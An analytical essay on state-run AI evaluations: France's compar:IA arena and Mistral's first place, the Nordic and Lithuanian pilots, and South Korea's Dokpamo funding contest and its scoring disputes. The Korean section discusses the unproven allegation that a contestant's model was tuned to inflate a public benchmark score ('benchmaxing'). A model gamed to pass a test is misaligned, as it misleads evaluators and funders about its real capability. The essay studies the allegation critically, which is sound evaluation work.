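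Excluding web access and other tools probably disadvantages the models trained most heavily to search, run code and check their own work, which include most frontier models. But a proprietary model that used a tool without the operators' knowledge would have an unfair advantage on questions about recent events.

These problems mostly favour proprietary models over open-weight ones. None gives Mistral an obvious advantage over Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can't explain why Mistral came first.

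### The French state's ties to Mistral

DINUM, one of compar:IA's two operators, is also a partner of Mistral. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), an agreement with DINUM, describes a partnership in which DINUM would test Mistral's proprietary models in the state's digital products until June 2026. Officials signed the agreement on 13 November 2025, within two weeks of the ranking.

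DINUM committed to providing civil servants with a chatbot by the end of 2025, built on "Mistral Medium V3" or a later version. The model that topped compar:IA's first ranking fits that description. The economy ministry's contribution was small, at most €129,849.19, but the trial's findings about what officials need were also meant to guide the state's purchasing decisions from mid-2026.

Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) reports that the minister Laurent Marcangeli announced a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants, with the eventual goal of offering Mistral's chatbot to all 5.7 million public servants in France. The state also has a financial interest in Mistral, because Bpifrance, the public investment bank, is an investor.

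National pride also gives the French state a reason to want Mistral at the top of a public ranking. A government dossier, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), counts more than 1,000 French AI startups and names Mistral first among the standouts. The state has promoted the company, invested in it and begun to build on its products.

None of this shows that anyone interfered. The compar:IA paper thanks two people at DINUM for their guidance, and neither signed the agreement. The partnership must also have been under discussion before the ranking appeared, so the ranking is very unlikely to have won Mistral the deal. But under the ISO standards, a tester should identify and manage this sort of relationship. The operators could easily have added a short statement beside the ranking that one of them was testing Mistral's models for government use.

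### Favouritism

The arena's design makes the crudest forms of favouritism difficult. Visitors vote before they know which models they are judging, so patriotic voters can't easily help Mistral unless they recognise its style. Invented votes would also be hard to hide because the data is public.

The full table doesn't look designed to favour Mistral, either. Three of the company's 12 entries in June ranked 104th, 107th and 108th, and the operators kept publishing the ranking after another model overtook Mistral Medium 3.1. This is only weak evidence of good faith, since an operator with a favourite might settle for second and third place.

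Blind voting and open data do not show whether the choice of models was fair. The June table has only one entry that could be a Gemini model from mid-2025, apparently 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model Google sold at the time, seems to be missing. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's most expensive model that autumn, also seems to be missing, since no Anthropic entry has its release date of August 2025. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was absent, Mistral Medium 3.1 ranked above Google's cheaper models but was not compared with its best one.

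Cost is an ordinary reason to leave such models out, and including them might not have changed the winner. A model that appears from its release date to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked tenth in June with 1114 points, well below the first-place model, which came out a month later and also appears to be Google's. Voters on compar:IA don't reliably prefer a company's largest model. Still, headlines about Mistral beating Google overstated what the ranking could show.

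### Real strength in French

aivancity argues that models trained on French text, such as Mistral's, have a clear advantage with French-speaking voters. This is plausible, and a preference for well-written French would be a perfectly good reason to vote for a model. It would also be exactly what a French arena ought to detect and an English one would miss.

The ranking itself gives only mixed support. Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model and Meta's 8-billion-parameter model were both released in July 2024, but in June Mistral's scored 773 and Meta's 872, which means voters would prefer the smaller American model about 64% of the time. Mistral was already a French company then, but its earlier model lacked whatever made Mistral Medium 3.1 popular. EuroLLM's 22-billion-parameter model, from a European project, ranked only 69th, while Chinese companies held two of the top ten places.

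Other models lead on tests with fixed answers. *Idioma Francês*, a page from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists the five highest-scoring models in French: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1 with 94 points, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 93. None is from Mistral. On compar:IA, the larger of OpenAI's two proprietary models from August 2025, apparently GPT-5, ranked 72nd in June. Its score of 992 implies that voters would choose Mistral Medium 3.1 over it about seven times in ten.

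This doesn't prove the voters wrong. Artificial Analysis draws on Global-MMLU-Lite, a translated set of multiple-choice questions that tests whether a model understands French well enough to reason in it. A model can pick the right option every time and still write French that reads like a translation. The leading scores are so close that the test barely separates the best models. Artificial Analysis also ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting, which the arena may not have used.

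Finding out whether Mistral's French is better would require experienced editors to mark answers from compar:IA's public conversations for grammar, idiom and register, without knowing which model wrote them. The benchmark results do rule out the stronger claim that Mistral Medium 3.1 was the most capable model for someone working in French.

General capability tests also place Mistral's models well below the leaders. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* ranks the immediate predecessor of the compar:IA leader, released in May 2025, 157th of 248 on an index that combines many benchmarks. It ranked 25th of 115 at its release. The gap has persisted with later models. Artificial Analysis's *Mistral* gives the company's best model, Large 4, a score of 26 on its general index. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, puts the leader on Artificial Analysis's tests, Google's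 Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60.

### A style that voters like

The remaining explanation is that people enjoy how Mistral Medium 3.1 writes. The apparent team member on Hacker News similarly said that the model did well because compar:IA does not correct its scores for style and most of its questions have nothing to do with code. The lack of coding questions would hurt Claude in particular, since programming is one of its main strengths. Mistral AI advertised Medium 3.1 as improving on both "tone" and performance.

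As a rough check, Epoch AI's index puts Mistral Medium 3 level with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If votes on compar:IA followed general capability, Medium 3.1 should finish only a little above that version of Claude. In June, Medium 3.1 was 211 points ahead of what is apparently the same Claude, which means voters would choose the Mistral model about 77% of the time. Medium 3.1 was an upgrade on Medium 3, but probably not a large enough one to explain that gap.

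The rank of Google's Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough for a laptop, is even odder. Gemma was 51st with 1030 points, while the old Claude was 89th with 935 and the 405-billion-parameter Meta model was 94th. It's very hard to believe that Gemma knew more or reasoned better than either, but it may well have given friendlier, longer or better organised answers to easy questions. Termignon and colleagues warn that length, confidence, emojis and a conversational manner can all attract votes when the information is no better.

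The team could measure how much of Mistral's lead comes from such things. DataChef's *How We Rank AI Models in Dutch* describes an arena that does so. DataChef noticed that its users preferred longer answers with headings, bullet points and bold text, whether or not the content was better. Its version of the Bradley–Terry model adds a term for each of four features: length, headings, lists and bold text. In simplified form:

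log-odds(A beats B) = (b_A − b_B) + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each β is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The software estimates the weights and the models' strengths together. Suppose A wins 60% of its matches against B, which is a log-odds of 0.405. If A's answers are usually longer and the extra length adds 0.2, A's strength accounts for the remaining 0.205. With answers of equal length, A would win about 55% of the time, so about half of its lead came from length.

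Correcting the ranking may remove some real merit, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information and lists can make instructions easier to follow. The four formatting features also don't capture warmth or tact, so the corrected ranking would not necessarily be the true one. Publishing both rankings would be most useful. If Mistral Medium 3.1 kept its place after the correction, the case that better French explains its rank would be stronger. If it fell twenty places, readers would know that its original rank depended heavily on length and formatting.

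A gap between votes and tests also appears outside France. In November 2026 Souissi found that OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than in human preferences, although Gemini 4 Carbon led both the tests and the commercial arena. Good models can lead both, but some companies' models consistently do better on one than the other, and the French ministry's involvement isn't needed to explain that pattern.

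On this evidence, style is the most likely main cause of Mistral's win. Good French may also have contributed, though the two overlap because natural phrasing is part of both. Favouritism in the voting or the score calculation is unlikely. Favouritism in the choice of opponents is possible, but it is a weak explanation because large models often do badly on the site.

### How people received the ranking

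aivancity published its critique on 17 November 2025. The school's main objection is sound: votes reward fluent and pleasant writing, and they cannot establish whether an answer is accurate. Other parts are weaker. The article complains that Google's models sit in the middle of the ranking, after reporting that they came second and third. It also puts the results down to voters' linguistic and cultural identity without any test that could separate this from style.

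The school publishes competing rankings of AI models, which it recommends in the same article as the most comprehensive and unbiased in the French-speaking market. Its objection about accuracy may still be right, but the school is not a neutral judge of how serious the problem is.

The operators had already conceded most of the argument. Plushcap's *Classement compar:IA*, a summary of the team's article on the ranking, reports that the team did not claim to identify the best model. It wanted the ranking to complement factual and technical evaluations, and it planned separate rankings by theme and an analysis by question difficulty. The leaderboard page also warns visitors that the scores are not an official recommendation and do not measure whether answers are true. The February paper called the ranking exploratory.

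The result circulates without those warnings. aivancity's references include a Le Journal du Net article with a headline about Mistral beating Google and OpenAI. Neither the warnings nor the range of places would fit in a headline, and Mistral could cite a first place from the French government without mentioning them.

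## Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania: one platform under several governments

The French team wants other countries to use compar:IA, and the French Ministry of Culture has named Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania as pilot countries. Foreign votes could help address doubts about the first French ranking, because a Danish official has much less reason than a French one to care how Mistral does. So far, only Denmark clearly has its own working site, and no Danish ranking seems to exist.

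### Denmark's ai-arenaen.dk

Denmark's Agency for Digital Government supports ai-arenaen.dk, which the French Ministry of Culture developed, according to *Are you all for European Values, Chose a European AI Service*, an article from the Danish think tank DataEthics.eu. Visitors can question two random models or choose the two themselves. The site lists 35 models from the United States, China and Europe, including the Danish chat.dk, the Swiss Apertus and Mistral's models.

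"Supports" could mean anything from funding the platform to endorsing it. The article gives no sums, and Termignon and colleagues say only that the expansion relies on bilateral partnerships, so it is unclear who pays for the models' answers and who decides which models to offer. The inclusion of chat.dk suggests that someone had Danish users in mind, but French officials could have added it as easily as Danish ones.

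Letting visitors choose the pair weakens the blind test. A Dane who picks chat.dk and Claude knows that one answer comes from each, and may recognise one of them by its style. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that pairs chosen by visitors supply 19% of the votes that name a winner on the French site. Anyone compiling a Danish ranking would have to leave out votes on chosen pairs or show that they make no difference.

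The Danish agency probably wants the data more than the ranking. Its 2019–2026 programme collects language data, models and tools to help companies build AI in Danish, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *A Common Danish Language Resource*. France started compar:IA for much the same reason.

The Danish site has no public vote count. The nearest figure comes from Termignon and colleagues, who counted 1,240 Danish prompts on compar:IA by 7 February 2026, 0.31% of the total. If Danes vote about as often as visitors to the French site, that makes roughly 450 votes. Each of the 35 models would then have about 25 comparisons and a margin of error of some 140 points either way. That margin is larger than the 134 points that separated first place from 57th in the French table of June 2026. The Danish total has presumably grown since February, but it would have to be far larger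 for a ranking to be informative.

Outsiders can't do the calculation themselves either, because the Danish arena doesn't yet offer the open data that is the best reason to trust the French ranking. In February the French team promised to publish data in other languages soon, "starting with Denmark", but in October the French Ministry of Culture still listed only one open dataset, of conversations in French.

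### Sweden and Lithuania

Sweden and Lithuania are further behind. In November 2025 the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry listed Swedish and Lithuanian among the platform's languages and quoted the French team as saying it was "currently deploying" in both countries. In June 2026 the ministry still described both deployments as pilots. Neither source names a Swedish or Lithuanian agency in charge, a budget, a list of models or a launch date, so it is safest to treat each deployment as a translated interface and a plan.

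By February, users had written almost no prompts in either language. Neither was among the ten most common languages on compar:IA, where Portuguese ranked tenth with 234 prompts, behind Latin with 259.

### How many votes a small language needs

The French team aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each language. If the low end is 20,000 votes, a site with 35 models would get about 1,140 comparisons per model, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. That is enough to separate good models from mediocre ones, but not to rank the leaders.

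France collected its 149,000 votes in twenty months, from a population of about 69 million. If people elsewhere voted at the same rate, Sweden would reach 20,000 votes in about a year and a half, Denmark in two and a half years and Lithuania in more than five. Models don't stay current that long. Mistral Medium 3.1 was deprecated nine months after its release, so a Lithuanian arena would still be collecting votes on it long afterwards.

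An operator could get the same precision with only about 5,700 votes by shortening the list to ten models. Denmark could collect that many in about nine months at the French rate. But the choice of models would then determine much of the result, and a government with a national model to promote could easily choose weak opponents.

Paying people to compare models may work better. If each comparison takes five minutes, 5,700 comparisons take 475 hours. At €30 an hour, that costs a little over €14,000, plus recruitment. A paid panel could also match the population by age and education, which an anonymous website can't do. The government would lose the spontaneous questions that the French team values, but that could be acceptable if it mainly wants to know which models write good Lithuanian.

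The countries could also pool their votes, since they share the software. Each model would get a common score for all languages plus a Danish adjustment, which would stay close to zero until there were enough Danish votes to justify a larger one. If models typically do 50 points better or worse in Danish than their common score suggests, a model's Danish score based on 450 Danish votes would depend about one third on those votes and two thirds on everyone else's. With 20,000 Danish votes, the Danish share would be about 96%.

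Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French ranking with LMArena's and found a rank correlation of 0.79 with LMArena's overall board and 0.78 with its board for French, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This gives some support for pooling, since preferences seem to carry over fairly well from one audience to another. But French is a widely spoken language, and models may fail in Lithuanian in ways that French votes would not reveal. Finding these failures is the main reason to have a Lithuanian arena, and pooling would hide them for as long as Lithuanian votes were scarce.

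### The Danoliterate study

Danish researchers had tried a small arena before the French software arrived. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of Danish language and culture with eight kinds of task, including questions from the Danish citizenship test. To check it against human opinion, they had volunteers compare 18 models in blind pairs, using 100 Danish prompts that the researchers had written or chosen, and collected 477 responses. The paper doesn't state how many volunteers took part, but they were disproportionately young men who worked with AI.

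The human ranking and the benchmark correlated at about 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 0.9. GPT-4 and Claude Opus did best on the benchmark. Both are long out of date, so the order of the models is only of historical interest, but the agreement between votes and test scores still matters.

The correlation between the Danish arena's ranking and the Danish benchmark is surprisingly high for so few votes. Each model had about 53 comparisons, which leaves a standard error of roughly 50 points. The French arena had more than 250 times as many votes when Zilinskas and colleagues compared its ranking with Epoch AI's capability index and found a correlation of 0.72 across 38 models. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the Danish benchmark tested Danish and Epoch AI's index covers general capability. The French correlation also varied widely by test, from 0.38 on a coding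 benchmark to 0.75 on a set of hard science questions.

The most likely explanation for the Danish result is that the 18 models differed greatly in quality. Random error in the votes pulls a correlation towards zero, and the effect is larger when the models are closer in strength. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 200 points, a standard error of 50 reduces a perfect correlation to about 0.97. If the standard deviation is 25 points, about what would be expected among the top thirty on the French board, the correlation falls to about 0.45. A few hundred votes can therefore separate models that handle Danish well from those that barely manage it, but would rank today's leading models mostly by chance.

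The volunteers may also have brought the votes closer to the results of a test with fixed answers, because people who work with AI are probably quicker than the average visitor to notice a wrong answer. Preset prompts stop people from asking only easy questions. A public site like ai-arenaen.dk has neither advantage, so I expect its votes to agree with a benchmark less closely than the votes in Holm and colleagues' study did.

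### What shared governance would change

For now France is in charge, and the code sits in a French government account. The account's May 2026 record on data.code.gouv.fr lists a contributor guide and a code of conduct, but no governance file. Termignon and colleagues want to turn the platform into a "digital common", a resource that its users maintain together, with shared governance in the medium term. The ministry says the participating countries still have to define what that means.

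The case for sharing control is that the governments favour different models. France has Mistral, while Denmark's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave 30.7 million kroner (about €4 million) to four Danish institutions for a project called Danish Foundation Models, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Ministry of Digital Affairs grants a total of 30.7 Million*. *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models* (Lundgreen, August 2026) presented Mimir, a Danish model from the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen. Neither country's officials gain anything if the other's model does well, so each side would have a motive to object if the other bent the rules.

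They would be much worse at catching mistakes they share. If both arenas buy answers from the same intermediary and it supplies a compressed copy of a model, that model will do badly in both countries. The matching rankings would then look like independent confirmation, even though both reflected the same error.

A single decision about the code can greatly change the ranking on the French leaderboard, compar:IA. By July 2026 it had begun correcting its scores for length and formatting by default. On 27 July, Mistral Medium 3.1 was second without the correction and 28th with it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 went from 47th to first. The French team evidently did not choose this default to protect Mistral, a French company. But Zilinskas, who works on compar:IA, and his two co-authors found no evidence that correcting for formatting brings the ranking closer to capability tests, and they recommend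 publishing both versions.

If the Danish site adopts the same default, a decision made in Paris will also reorder the Danish ranking. A few hundred Danish votes are too few to estimate the correction reliably, so Denmark would have to use the French estimate and assume that Danish voters have the same tastes as French ones.

France and Denmark may compete over Mistral and Mimir, but both would like European models to do well against American and Chinese ones, and no exchange between the governments would offset that shared interest. The ministry calls its goal a "European digital common". The Danish article about ai-arenaen.dk urges readers to choose a European service, largely because six models, when asked, described European AI as respectful of privacy and welfare. A model's description of itself is poor evidence of how it behaves. A board of only European governments might well catch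 a bias towards France but overlook one towards Europe.

Shared governance would therefore help most if it gave each country something it could do alone. Danish and French statisticians could recompute each other's scores from the raw votes. Each country could buy a sample of answers from a different supplier and compare them with those shown to visitors on its partner's arena. The countries could also agree on a written rule for admitting models, and announce changes to the scoring before anyone knew which models would gain. The open licence gives the smaller countries some leverage, because any of them can copy the code and leave. But a country that left would have to maintain the software itself, and Lithuania would be doing so for an arena that might take five years to collect its first 20,000 votes.

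## South Korea: a government scoring the models it funds

South Korea's best-known state evaluation of AI models is a funding contest, not a public arena like compar:IA. The Ministry of Science and ICT pays Korean companies to build large models, scores the results in stages and drops the weakest teams. Citizens take part only as a recruited panel, and they rate every model from 1 to 5. The scores decide who gets public money, so everyone involved has a stronger interest in the results than in France, which has ties to Mistral but doesn't use compar:IA's ranking to allocate funding.

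Koreans call the project Dokpamo, short for "independent AI foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build products on. Five teams began work in August 2025. According to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), the original goal was 95% of the performance of the world's best models.

The main prize is computing power. Kim (2026) reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* that support rose from about 500 of Nvidia's B200 chips in late 2025 to 768 in the first half of 2026. The ministry planned about 1,000 for the second half, at a cost of 40 billion won for each surviving team.

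Two state agencies help the ministry. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) manages the reviewers and handles objections, and the National Information Society Agency (NIA) supplies some of the tests. ETRI, a government-funded research institute, was also among the contestants, as a member of a consortium led by the company NC AI. The ministry eliminated that consortium in the first round.

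### The first round and the home-grown rule

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Each team could earn 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from ten outside experts and 25 from 49 professional users, who tried websites built on the models. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, and the five teams averaged 79.7.

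Some of those points were easier to earn than they look. Ten of the benchmark points seem to have depended on how a model compared with a target model that the team had chosen for itself, and both LG and another team, Upstage, earned all ten. LG also received all 25 user points. It's hard to believe that 49 people all gave top marks, so the ministry probably gave the best team full marks and scaled the others to match. LG's total fell to 69.0 in August, when the ministry used plain ratings, so the fall doesn't show that LG's model had become worse.

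The ministry removed Naver Cloud, part of the company behind Korea's biggest search engine, for breaking a rule about home-grown technology. The project required each team to start with untrained weights (the numbers a model learns during training) and train them itself. Naver had taken the weights of its video and audio encoders from an existing open model and left them unchanged. Encoders turn images or audio into numbers the rest of the model can process.

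Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reproduces the briefing at which the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, defended the decision. Ryu said developers commonly use outside encoders, and that the problem was using the weights "as-is". Naver explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system, but the ministry said the explanation came too late to count. Naver accepted the decision and chose not to reapply.

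A government may reasonably attach such a condition to its money, since a country that wants control over its AI may not want to depend on outside components. But a borrowed encoder doesn't make a model less capable, so Naver's removal isn't evidence of how good its model was. The rule was also too vague, given its consequences. At the same briefing, the ministry promised more specific standards for later rounds, with different scores for different degrees of in-house training. Under such standards, Naver might have passed with a lower score.

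The removals left one place empty. In February the ministry held an extra selection and gave the place to Motif Technologies, a startup that caused most of the arguments in the second round.

### The second round

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG would go forward and Motif would not. The benchmark, expert and user shares were still 40, 35 and 25 points, but an outside index from Artificial Analysis now supplied 25 of the benchmark points and NIA's tests the other 15. The ministry also split the user points, giving 15 to professional users and 10 to a new panel of citizens.

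Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the full results:

| Team | Artificial Analysis (25) | NIA tests (15) | Experts (35) | Professional users (15) | Citizens (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
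| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

For the panel of professional users, the ministry picked 50 heads of AI startups who had used AI models extensively in their development work, and 49 took part. For the citizens' panel, it recruited volunteers, set quotas for sex and age based on the national register of residents, and drew 200 people at random, of whom 185 took part. It checked both panels for conflicts of interest.

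This is better in one respect than compar:IA, whose operators don't know who their voters are. The quotas make the panel resemble the population in age and sex, but they can't correct for volunteers probably being keener on AI than most people.

It is worse in another respect, because the panellists knew which company had made each model and each team supplied its own website for the test. Their ratings therefore reflected the model, the site and whatever they already thought of the company. The ministry said it had asked them to judge the content of the answers and not the design of the site, but people can't easily separate the two when a site is slow or confusing.

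### How the user panels decided the result

Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, the lowest-scoring team to advance. Without the two user panels, which carried a quarter of the points, Upstage would have had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, so LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. Without the expert scores, Motif would still have finished last.

Luck in choosing the panellists can't explain Motif's low ratings. Citizens gave Motif an average of 2.85 out of 5 and the next lowest team, Upstage, 3.65. Professionals gave them 2.80 and 3.59. If individual ratings typically vary by about one point, chance would shift the gap between two teams by about 0.1 points in the larger panel and 0.2 in the smaller one, far less than the actual gaps of about 0.8. The order of the other three teams is much less certain. Among citizens, LG led SK Telecom by three rating points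 out of about 700.

Motif argued that famous names had influenced the panels. This criticism is fair, since SK Telecom and LG are household names in Korea and a blind test would have cost little. But fame probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Upstage is also a startup, and it beat Motif by nearly the same margin in both panels. If fame were the main cause, it should have influenced ordinary citizens more than people who run AI companies.

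Motif may simply have supplied a worse service. It joined the project about a month after the others had begun the second stage. Its deadline was correspondingly later, but the other teams had already taken a service through one round of testing. The published totals don't show which answers or features the panellists disliked, so Motif's engineers would have learned little from them about what to fix. The company also complained about this.

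### What a 16-point lead was worth

Motif's other main complaint concerned the Artificial Analysis index, on which it had scored 47.4, against 37.4 for Upstage, 35.0 for SK Telecom and 31.0 for LG. Its lead of more than 16 points over LG on the index translated into only about four points in the contest.

Before the ministry released the scores, Park (2026), in *[Op-Ed] Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, called for disclosure of the conversion formula and thought it highly likely that NIA's tests had largely eroded Motif's lead. The released figures show that Motif lost almost no ground to LG on those tests, so the lead shrank in the conversion. The figures are consistent with dividing the index, which runs from 0 to 100, by four to give a mark out of 25, so that 47.4 becomes 11.9.

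The formula still gave the index less influence on the result than its 25 points suggest, because no model comes close to a score of 100. In mid-August the leader, a version of Claude Opus, had 63, which would have earned 15.8 points.

Motif would still have come last under some other reasonable formulas, but not all of them. If the ministry had given the best Korean team all 25 points and scaled the others to it, Motif would have finished third with 78.9 points and LG fourth with 77.6. Scaling the scores to the world leader's 63 would have fit the project's stated goal better, and Motif would still have come last, by about 0.8 points. It would also have come last, by 0.6 points, if the index had counted for all 40 benchmark points under the formula the ministry used.

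Upstage had the highest raw total in the NIA scores, 732.4 against SK Telecom's 728.7, yet SK Telecom received a tenth of a contest point more. The difference did not affect the outcome. NIA presumably gave some subjects more weight than others, but it did not publish a formula that would confirm this.

### Why the tests and the panels disagreed

A column on Motif's objection, 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, describes the Artificial Analysis index as a combination of nine tests, all in English. Agent tasks (jobs of many steps in which the model uses software tools) carry 34% of the weight, coding and scientific reasoning 24% each, and general ability 18%. A citizen who asks a chatbot for help in Korean is testing something else, so a model could legitimately come first on the index and last with the panel.

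Weak Korean could explain part of the disagreement. Motif came last on NIA's tests, which include Korean, but only 0.1 points behind LG, while the citizens rated LG's model almost a full point higher out of 5. A model that does about as well as its rival on Korean tests may still write stiff Korean, or the gap in the citizens' ratings may come from the websites. A blind comparison of all four models on the same plain web page could have distinguished between these explanations.

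Motif's last place with the experts is weaker evidence about the model than the benchmark or the user ratings. The ten experts read the teams' submitted documents and questioned the teams over about five days. They awarded up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for achievements and plans, and 15 for wider effects and contributions. Park observes that most of the comments the ministry published praised business activities, such as Upstage's link with the Daum web portal and its use of Korean chips. A government that funds industry has good reason to consider a model's effect on the national economy, but doing so doesn't measure the model itself.

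LG came last on the outside index but first with the experts. In Kim's *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo* (2026), an unnamed expert wonders whether the conflict-of-interest rules had excluded the people who understood model building best. This is a problem for a small country, since anyone in Korea who has recently trained a large model has quite likely worked for a contestant or hopes to. Foreign reviewers would be one solution, and the organisers apparently considered foreign professors.

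None of these scores shows how Korean models compare in use with the world's best, since the panels tried only the four entries. The outside index was the only part of the contest that measured how far the companies had to go. According to Money Today, a model needed more than 57 points on the index to meet the project's 95% goal, and even Motif fell about ten points short.

### The allegation that Motif tuned its model to the test

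Motif's rivals suspected that its high benchmark score came from "benchmaxing", which means training a model to do well on a particular test without making it much better at anything else. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, approached contestants around the time of a machine-learning conference in Korea in July. 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, reports industry claims that the company offered to raise scores on specific benchmarks.

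AfterQuery later announced on LinkedIn that it had been the only data partner for Motif's model. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) quotes an official at a rival company who challenged Motif to publish its scores from before and after the partnership. Motif replied that the work aimed to improve the model's performance as an agent, not only its benchmark score. 이 adds that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. Motif denied doing any special training to raise its score, and nobody established any wrongdoing.

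The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to look into it, and the company replied that it had "found no evidence to substantiate claims of systematic memorization or overfitting". Overfitting means learning particular examples so closely that the skill fails on new ones. This finding counts in Motif's favour, and crude memorisation probably would have left traces. But Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, not the data its developer used, so it couldn't rule out subtler tuning. It was also defending its own index, and it sells custom benchmarking services, as 이 notes.

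Motif's dealings with AfterQuery would matter less if the training had taught the model to do the underlying work and not just to pass the test. New tasks that require the same skills usually show which it has learned. The ministry asked the index's operator about memorisation, but it would have learned more by commissioning new agent and coding tasks and comparing all four models on them.

The contest's rules made some tuning likely, whoever took part. The ministry told the teams in advance that one public index would carry a quarter of the marks, and computing worth billions of won depended on the total. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, regularly changes its tests and weights to stop developers from tuning models to them. 이 objects that the ministry turned this changing index into a fixed target.

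### From averages to full scores

After the first round, the ministry refused to publish most scores, to protect the companies. On 18 August it released even less, giving only the names of the three winners, the average score in each category and the gap between first and fourth place. That afternoon, Han (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*, reported Motif's total of 65.8 and its scores from the benchmark, expert and user evaluations.

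Two days later the ministry named the leader in each category and published the leaders' scores. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* reports that the ministry had held back scores because, after January, the winner had gained more recognition than its score justified, while the others risked a stigma. That worry is sensible, and compar:IA's first ranking had a similar effect on headlines. But hiding the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the public then learns only who lost, which is the most damaging fact for a startup.

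Motif had at first accepted the result, but on 27 August it objected formally and asked for the detailed scores. The other teams agreed to their release, and the ministry published them that evening. The ministry said it had settled the criteria with all four teams after several rounds of talks, and that none had objected to the final version, which included the weights Motif was now disputing. It described the criteria as a "moving target" that had to change every six months to keep up with the technology.

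The release lets outsiders recompute the totals and test other weights, but they still can't check the expert scores, the largest single component. An official from one of the contestants told 장 and colleagues that nobody could tell how the ministry had chosen the experts or what standards they had applied. Another answered that naming the experts would prevent them from serving again. Publishing each expert's marks and reasons without names would largely address both concerns.

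NIPA rejected Motif's objection on 10 September. The document sent to the company reportedly contained no specific reasons, though the ministry promised to explain them separately (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). The review had focused on whether the ministry followed its own procedure. NIPA had also helped run the evaluation, so even a well-reasoned rejection would have carried limited weight.

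### Who writes the tests and who judges

The roles of tester and model developer already overlapped before this project. In September 2023 NIA and Upstage, which was developing language models at the time, launched the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models on Korean tasks and let any developer submit one. According to The Korea Times' *Upstage to create AI model evaluation platform with state-run agency*, Upstage built data for the leaderboard, including a test of Korean common sense made with researchers at Korea University.

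*Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes test sets that the operators kept private, and its analysis of data leaks supports that choice. Keeping questions private stops most developers from training on them, but not a developer that helped write them. The public then depends on how strictly that company separates its test writers from its model builders. The arrangement gave a young field a useful Korean benchmark when few others could have built one, but it wouldn't meet ISO's requirements for a Type A inspection body, which may not make the things it inspects.

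Three years later, NIA supplied tests for a contest in which Upstage was competing, and Upstage had the highest raw total on them. There is no sign that the 2026 tests reused the old material or that Upstage saw them early. Upstage's lead was tiny and disappeared when the raw totals were converted to contest points. Still, the ministry could have prevented the question by publishing a statement about the earlier partnership and who wrote the new tests.

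The minister responsible for the project, Bae Kyung-hoon, led LG AI Research until he joined the government in 2025. LG's third place is poor evidence of favouritism, and outside experts and panels awarded most of its points. But his ministry chose the experts, the weights and the conversion formula, and LG would have lost its place under some alternative choices. An independent body separating the minister from the scoring would protect both LG's reputation and public money.

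*독파모 평가위원 중복 논란 재점화…국감서 심사 공정성 도마* (김, 2026) reports other problems that the opposition member of parliament Kim Jang-kyom raised in October. Kim Jang-kyom found that about 67% of the professional users had served in both rounds, so most of them already knew the three established teams' services when they first tried Motif's. Five of the eight reviewers who made the extra selection in February had also judged earlier stages. NIPA's head said that no expert had served in both main rounds, and promised to look into the overlap in the February selection.

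NIA also faced criticism for a hurried schedule and for having too few people to check its mathematics questions. As 이 reported in *독파모 수학 시험지 부실 지적…NIA "외부 검증 마쳐"* (2026), the agency answered that outside experts had verified the questions. Parliament can publicly question a state evaluation, which is one advantage over a private one, but in this case the answers came two months after Motif had lost its funding.

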